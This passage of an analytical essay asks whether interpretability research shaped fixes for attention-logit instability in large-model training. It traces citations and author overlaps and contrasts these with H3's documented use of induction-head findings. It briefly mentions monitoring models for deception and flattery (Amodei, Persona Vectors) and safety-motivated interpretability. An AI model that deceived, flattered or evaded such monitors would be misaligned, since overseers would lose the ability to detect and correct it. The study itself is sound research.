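It could still hold for others, since an extra key or a gate is easy to add to an attention block. A team that used the gate from Bondarenko and colleagues would be drawing partly on Clark and colleagues' analysis of BERT. Crediting interpretability with a fix for unstable training would also require a comparison in which a run diverges without the gate and succeeds with it. The ViT-22B report includes such a comparison for QK normalization.

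## Citations, authorship and testimony about a contribution from interpretability

Interpretability research could have influenced training teams even though their published remedies came from elsewhere. Researchers sometimes cite a study for one result but also take a more general idea from it, or carry over a habit from earlier work without citing anything. Justin Gilmer, whom Djolonga and colleagues credit with their remedy, had co-written three interpretability papers by 2018. Reference lists, author lists and first-hand accounts can each reveal only part of this influence.

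### Interpretability work in the reference lists

Djolonga and colleagues cite about 120 works. Only one is plainly an interpretability method: Integrated Gradients, which Sundararajan, Taly and Yan introduced in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017). It divides the credit for a classifier's output F among the pixels of an image:

credit of pixel i = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · average of ∂F/∂xᵢ on the straight path from x′ to x

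Here x is the image and x′ is a plain gray baseline without content. The credits add up to the difference between F(x) and F(x′). The ViT-22B team approximated the average with 1,024 steps and made maps for three images, using copies of the model from before and after the last phase of training. The model was less sensitive near the edges of image patches, and the team suggested that future work could fix this. Interpretability therefore produced an idea for improving ViT-22B, but the idea did not concern attention logits, and QK normalization had already stabilized the run that the maps came from.

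Two other works on the list are borderline cases. Cordonnier, Loukas and Jaggi (2019), in *On the Relationship between Self-Attention and Convolutional Layers*, asked whether trained attention layers behave like the filters in older image models. Djolonga and colleagues cite the paper for a way of pooling tokens. Geirhos and colleagues (2019) found that many image classifiers rely on texture rather than shape. The ViT-22B team used a test based on this finding, and one version of their model relied on shape 87% of the time, compared with 96% for humans. The team also used probing, but to measure how useful the model's activations were for other tasks.

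None of the 53 works that Wortsman and colleagues cite is clearly an interpretability method. They mention *LLM.int8()* (Dettmers, Lewis and colleagues, 2022) as an example of a similar experimental approach because it measured how outlier features change with model size. Dettmers and colleagues wanted to run large models with less memory, so their paper is not interpretability research, although Anthropic's researchers later tried to explain the outliers it described. Wortsman and colleagues cite the paper in a discussion of related work and do not credit Dettmers with the idea of plotting internal quantities against model size.

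The 2020 study by Merrill and colleagues, which is partly interpretability research, has a better claim to a contribution. It is the only citation in these lists that links work of this kind to the cause of the instability. But Wortsman and colleagues use only its measurements of weight growth, and QK normalization already existed by then. Merrill and colleagues can claim part of an explanation, but not the diagnosis or remedy, and their work was not motivated by safety.

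A third case, *The Slingshot Mechanism* (Thilak, Littwin and colleagues, 2022), is a study of optimizers. It can look like interpretability work because it deals with grokking, which interpretability researchers later studied intensively. In grokking, a model suddenly starts to generalize long after memorizing its training data. The small-model paper cites the study on output logits. Three of its authors, Littwin, Zhai and Susskind, also wrote the Apple paper on attention entropy collapse.

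That paper, by Zhai and colleagues, cites more than 50 works, mostly on optimization, normalization and the tasks in its experiments. The closest to interpretability is *Attention is Not All You Need* (Dong, Cordonnier and Loukas, 2021), which breaks the output of an attention network into contributions from different paths through its heads. Dong and colleagues used this to show that in a network made only of attention, all token vectors quickly become alike as depth increases. They mainly study the architecture, not what a particular trained model has learned. Zhai and colleagues contrast this "rank collapse" with entropy collapse. Rank collapse makes gradients vanish, whereas entropy collapse leaves the attention matrix with a high rank and tends to make gradients larger.

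Zhai and colleagues could also have drawn on interpretability, where researchers often change something inside a network to test what it does, for their experiment with artificially concentrated attention. They describe the experiment in the same causal terms, asking whether a stable run would have stayed stable if someone had forced its attention to collapse, and they cite Judea Pearl's textbook *Causality* for this.

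| Cited by | Cited work | Cited for | Interpretability by stated aim? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Djolonga and colleagues | Integrated Gradients | Maps of influential pixels | Yes |
| Djolonga and colleagues | Cordonnier and colleagues | Pooling tokens | Partly |
| Djolonga and colleagues | Geirhos and colleagues | Testing for shape and texture | Partly; it studies behavior more than internals |
| Wortsman and colleagues | Dettmers and colleagues | A similar experimental approach | No |
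| Wortsman and colleagues | Merrill and colleagues | Growth of weights | Partly |
| Wortsman and colleagues | Thilak and colleagues | Output logit divergence | No |
| Zhai and colleagues | Dong and colleagues | A contrast with entropy collapse | Partly |

The section of *Kimi K2* that introduces MuonClip cites earlier work on optimizers and on the two existing remedies, soft-capping and QK normalization, but no interpretability research.

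Safety researchers do appear in these lists, but for other reasons. The ViT-22B report cites four papers led by Dan Hendrycks, later director of the Center for AI Safety, because it uses his tests of how image models handle unusual inputs. Wortsman and colleagues cite him for GELU, a function used in their feed-forward networks. Counting citations to safety researchers would therefore greatly exaggerate the role of safety-motivated interpretability.

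### People who worked on both subjects

The author lists show a stronger connection than the citations. Gilmer is one of about 40 authors of the ViT-22B report, though not one of its six core contributors. Jasmijn Bastings, another author of the report, had co-written a 2020 paper on whether attention weights can explain a language model's decisions. Gilmer is also a senior author of the small-model paper, with Jaehoon Lee and Simon Kornblith. According to its contribution statement, Kornblith was the lead adviser and hosted the internship during which Wortsman did the research. Jascha Sohl-Dickstein took part in the weekly brainstorming meetings. Andrea Schioppa is not an author of either paper, but was one of Gilmer's two co-authors on the unpublished study.

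Gilmer and Sohl-Dickstein had worked together on *SVCCA* (Raghu, Gilmer and colleagues, 2017), whose subtitle mentions both learning dynamics and interpretability. The method compares what two layers represent, or what one layer represents at two points in training. It first reduces each layer's activations to their main directions, then finds pairs of directions whose values rise and fall together across many inputs. Lower layers settled into their final form before higher ones, so the researchers suggested freezing the lower layers early to save computation.

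So by 2017, two of the people later involved in stability research had already used measurements from inside a network to change how it trains. This makes an influence from interpretability more plausible than it appears from the reference lists. Any such influence would have come from the habit of taking these measurements, because SVCCA itself could not have revealed the instability. SVCCA relies on correlations, which don't depend on scale. For example, the values 1, 2 and 3 correlate perfectly with 100, 200 and 300. If all the queries in a layer became 100 times longer, the SVCCA result would stay the same.

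Kornblith's best-known work on comparing representations has the same limitation. In *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (2019), Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues proposed this measure, in its simplest form:

similarity = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ · ‖YᵀY‖)

X and Y are the activations of two layers for the same inputs, with the averages subtracted, and the bars stand for the square root of the sum of squared entries. Making X 100 times larger multiplies both the numerator and the denominator by 10,000, so the ratio stays the same. Ignoring scale is useful for asking whether two networks have learned the same thing, but the ViT-22B failure was mainly a change in scale.

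Gilmer's other two interpretability papers are less closely related to training. "Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution" (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2018) tests how much a human concept affects a classifier, such as how much stripes affect its recognition of zebras. "Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) replaces a model's trained weights with random ones. Some methods for highlighting important pixels still produced nearly the same pictures, so those pictures couldn't explain what the model had learned.

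There may be a more direct technical link through Schioppa. In *Scaling Up Influence Functions* (2022), Schioppa, Zablotskaia and colleagues trace a model's prediction back to its training examples. Apart from the sign, the influence of an example is:

influence = g_testᵀ H⁻¹ g_train

The two g vectors are gradients of the loss on the test case and the training example, and H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss. For a Transformer, H is far too large to invert, so the researchers approximate it from its most important directions, which they find with Arnoldi iteration.

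The largest eigenvalue of the same matrix is the sharpness, which Gilmer and Cohen had studied as a cause of unstable training. Zhai and colleagues calculated the five largest eigenvalues after every epoch, using 32,768 images and Lanczos iteration, the version of Arnoldi's procedure for symmetric matrices. Schioppa's experience with influence functions would have been useful in such work and may be why he joined the unpublished study, though this is a guess without the study itself. If so, interpretability contributed a numerical technique but not a discovery about how models represent information.

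Two of these earlier papers give reasons for explaining models that could count as safety motives, if risks from AI include biased or unaccountable decisions. "Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" mentions regulation, debugging and detecting bias, and the zebra paper mentions debugging and making sure that models reflect human values. The SVCCA paper presents its work mainly as a way to understand and improve neural networks. None of the papers is about preventing advanced AI from escaping human control, which is the concern behind much of today's safety-motivated interpretability.

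Some connections between interpretability and training research are also likely by chance, because many researchers work at a few large laboratories and have changed subjects at least once. For example, Zhai and colleagues thank Samy Bengio for help with the writing. Bengio and Ari Morcos had co-written a 2018 follow-up to SVCCA, and Morcos had worked with Wortsman on training models in low precision. Such connections show that a training team had access to ideas from interpretability, but an account of how somebody found the instability is better evidence that the team used them.

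### First-hand accounts from training teams

Su gives the most detailed account of how a remedy came about. The idea for QK-Clip came to him in a "flash of inspiration" after several failed attempts. He concludes that when there is a clear metric, one should control it directly instead of adjusting things that might affect it. One can do this without knowing what an attention head does.

Su calls the max logit an indicator of outliers. Interpretability researchers also use the word "outlier", but it is too common to show where he got the idea, and he supports the claim with an inequality about weight matrices. The outside ideas he names are Google's soft-capping and QK normalization, and a theory that shares his assumption about Adam's updates. He mentions no interpretability work, though it could have influenced him without his remembering or noticing.

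Zhang, Roller and colleagues at Meta gave an earlier account of activation-norm instability in *OPT* (2022), which describes how they trained a language model with 175 billion parameters. They also released the engineers' logbook. When the loss diverged, they lowered the learning rate and restarted from an earlier checkpoint. They noticed that divergence coincided with spikes in the activation norm of the last layer, and from then on they preferred restart points after which this norm fell instead of growing without limit.

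OPT's developers were therefore using an activation norm to manage a failing run in early 2022, about a year before the ViT-22B report and two years before Chameleon. They had found a correlation and did not test whether the norm caused the divergence. By their account, they started from a crash and looked for any number that could help them choose a checkpoint. The ViT-22B and Kimi teams describe working the same way, and this approach requires no background in interpretability.

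### When a model designer did acknowledge interpretability

The language model H3 is an example of acknowledged influence from interpretability. In *Hungry Hungry Hippos*, Fu, Dao and colleagues (2022) wanted to improve state space models, which process text while updating a memory of fixed size. This means they need less computation than attention on long texts, but they were worse at modeling language. To find out why, the researchers used two artificial tasks, one of them based on Anthropic's research on induction heads, which the paper cites.

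An induction head looks for an earlier occurrence of the current token and predicts that the token that followed it then will come next. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues described how such heads form in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022), and argued that they account for much of a Transformer's ability to learn from its prompt. They present mechanistic interpretability as a way to address safety problems, so their work is safety-motivated in the sense used here.

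In Fu and colleagues' version of the task, a model had to recall the token that had followed a special marker earlier in the sequence. Attention solved it every time, while two existing state space designs were right only about 36% and 7% of the time. The researchers then built a layer that could do what the others could not. In simplified form:

output = Q ⊙ D( S(K) ⊙ V )

Q, K and V are queries, keys and values, and ⊙ is entry-by-entry multiplication. S can delay the keys by one position, and D keeps a running memory. Suppose a text contains A followed by B, and later A again. When the model reads B, the delayed key belongs to A, so the layer stores A's key with B's value. When A appears again, its query matches the stored key and retrieves B. The new layer solved the task perfectly.

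It also helped with real text. H3 came within 0.4 points of a Transformer on perplexity, a measure of prediction error. A 125-million-parameter version that kept two attention layers beat the Transformer by 1.0 points. *Mamba* (Gu and Dao, 2023), a later and better-known state space model, also used induction heads as a test.

In this case, each step from the interpretability finding to the improved model is documented. Researchers described a mechanism, others turned it into a test, existing designs failed the test, and a new design passed it. The papers cite the interpretability work where they use it. No comparable sequence exists for QK normalization or QK-Clip.

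H3 also weakens the excuse that researchers who build models missed interpretability work because it appeared outside the usual academic channels. Olsson and colleagues first published their work on Anthropic's own website in March 2022, and by December a university team was using and crediting it. The comparison is imperfect, because a finding about attention was central to H3's explanation of why attention was better. A training team that had only picked up the habit of plotting activations would have less reason to cite anyone.

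### What laboratories mean by debugging a model

When laboratories describe interpretability as a debugging tool, they usually mean a tool for correcting a model's behavior. In *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Dario Amodei (2025), the head of Anthropic, compares it to a brain scan. Developers would scan a model for problems such as a tendency to deceive, train it to correct them and then scan it again. A model can have such problems even if its loss curve is smooth, so finding them is a different task from diagnosing exploding attention logits, which may prevent a model from ever being released.

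*Persona Vectors* (Chen, Arditi and colleagues, 2025), which Anthropic helped produce, comes closer to monitoring a training run. The researchers found directions in a model's activations that correspond to traits such as flattery or a tendency to make things up. By tracking activations along these directions during fine-tuning, they could detect changes in the model's character and identify the training data responsible. One of their test models was Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which fine-tunes stably despite its high max logit. Because their monitor measures movement in a chosen direction and the max logit measures the size of a score regardless of its meaning, each could miss what the other detects.

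The best recent example of the two subjects meeting is *Gated Attention for Large Language Models* (2025), from Alibaba's Qwen team. Qiu, Wang and colleagues compared some 30 variants of attention in models with up to 15 billion parameters. The most successful variant simply multiplies each head's output by a learned gate with values between zero and one. The gate made training more stable and allowed higher learning rates. It also reduced massive activations and the tendency of heads to attend to the first token.

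The Qwen researchers used these phenomena, which interpretability researchers had studied in finished models, to explain why their gate helps. This was a real but late contribution to understanding stability. Interpretability seems to have helped the team understand their result more than find it, since gates of various kinds were already common in neural networks and the team say they chose theirs after a broad comparison of designs.

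### The debate about capabilities

Whether interpretability helps people train more powerful models also matters for safety policy, because if it does, publishing the research could speed up the development of systems that the researchers consider dangerous. Nate Soares (2023), of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, supports interpretability research but argues in *If Interpretability Research Goes Well, It May Get Dangerous* that researchers should keep private any results that could significantly advance AI capabilities.

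Hobbhahn and Chan (2023) make a more detailed proposal in *Should We Publish Mechanistic Interpretability Research?* They argue that understanding networks better suggests ways to improve them. They reject a single rule because the balance of benefits differs between projects. Instead, they recommend openly publishing work that has little potential to advance capabilities and first sharing riskier work with a small group of trusted people.

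Segerie (2023) is more critical in *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability*. He doubts that interpretability will do much for safety and thinks it could be harmful overall. The two claims are in some tension, since research too weak to reveal dangerous behavior might also be too weak to improve models much. But both can be true, because a rough insight may be enough to suggest a better design, while ruling out deception would take a nearly complete understanding.

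According to an older argument, some effect on capabilities is desirable. In *Chris Olah's Views on AGI Safety* (2019), Evan Hubinger writes that Olah, a founder of mechanistic interpretability, hoped researchers would move from trial and error to deliberate design. Models built that way might be easier to understand and control. H3 is a small example of deliberate design, though it was built to predict text better, not to be safer.

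The history of attention logits is evidence that interpretability matters less for keeping training stable than for designing new architectures. To stabilize training, teams needed to know only that the logits were growing and that limiting them helped. Logging the maximum logit and normalizing the query and key vectors were enough, and several groups arrived at similar solutions independently. Fu and colleagues, by contrast, needed to know what attention does to design a substitute for it. Someone worried about speeding up capabilities should therefore be more concerned about findings that specify a useful mechanism than about plots of activation norms.

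### How much a missing citation proves

A missing citation is weak evidence in this field because researchers often leave out relevant work. Djolonga and colleagues do not cite the 2020 translation study, and Zhai and colleagues do not cite the ViT-22B report. Training researchers who omit one another's papers could also fail to mention a blog post or a conversation with an interpretability researcher.

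A missing citation is weaker evidence against influence from interpretability if influenced teams rarely acknowledge it. Suppose there was a 30% chance, before looking at the references, that interpretability had influenced a team. If an influenced team would mention this half the time, finding no mention lowers the chance to about 18%. If it would do so one time in ten, the chance falls only to 28%. Checking more papers helps less than it seems to, because many come from the same laboratories and share authors.

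Closed laboratories are a bigger problem. Anthropic stated in March 2023 that it generally does not publish capabilities research, to avoid accelerating progress. If its interpretability researchers had helped to rescue a training run, the company would have had a reason not to disclose it. OpenAI and Google have also become less open about how they train their largest models. The public record is therefore least complete for the companies where interpretability researchers and training teams work side by side.

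The case against a hidden influence from interpretability on ViT-22B rests on earlier publications as well as citations. No known interpretability study from before February 2023 had linked growing attention logits to a diverging loss, so there was no published finding to borrow. The researchers need not have learned to look inside networks from interpretability either, since the CogView and OPT reports show that engineers were already doing so. Optimization research by Gilmer and Cohen was also a more direct source for the same measurements.

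Drafts of the unpublished study by Gilmer, Schioppa and Cohen would be the most useful missing evidence, especially if they are dated and explain why the researchers first examined the attention logits. Internal messages and training logs from Google could also show who suggested the measurement. Interviews would help, though recollections several years later are less reliable than a logbook like the one Meta released for OPT.
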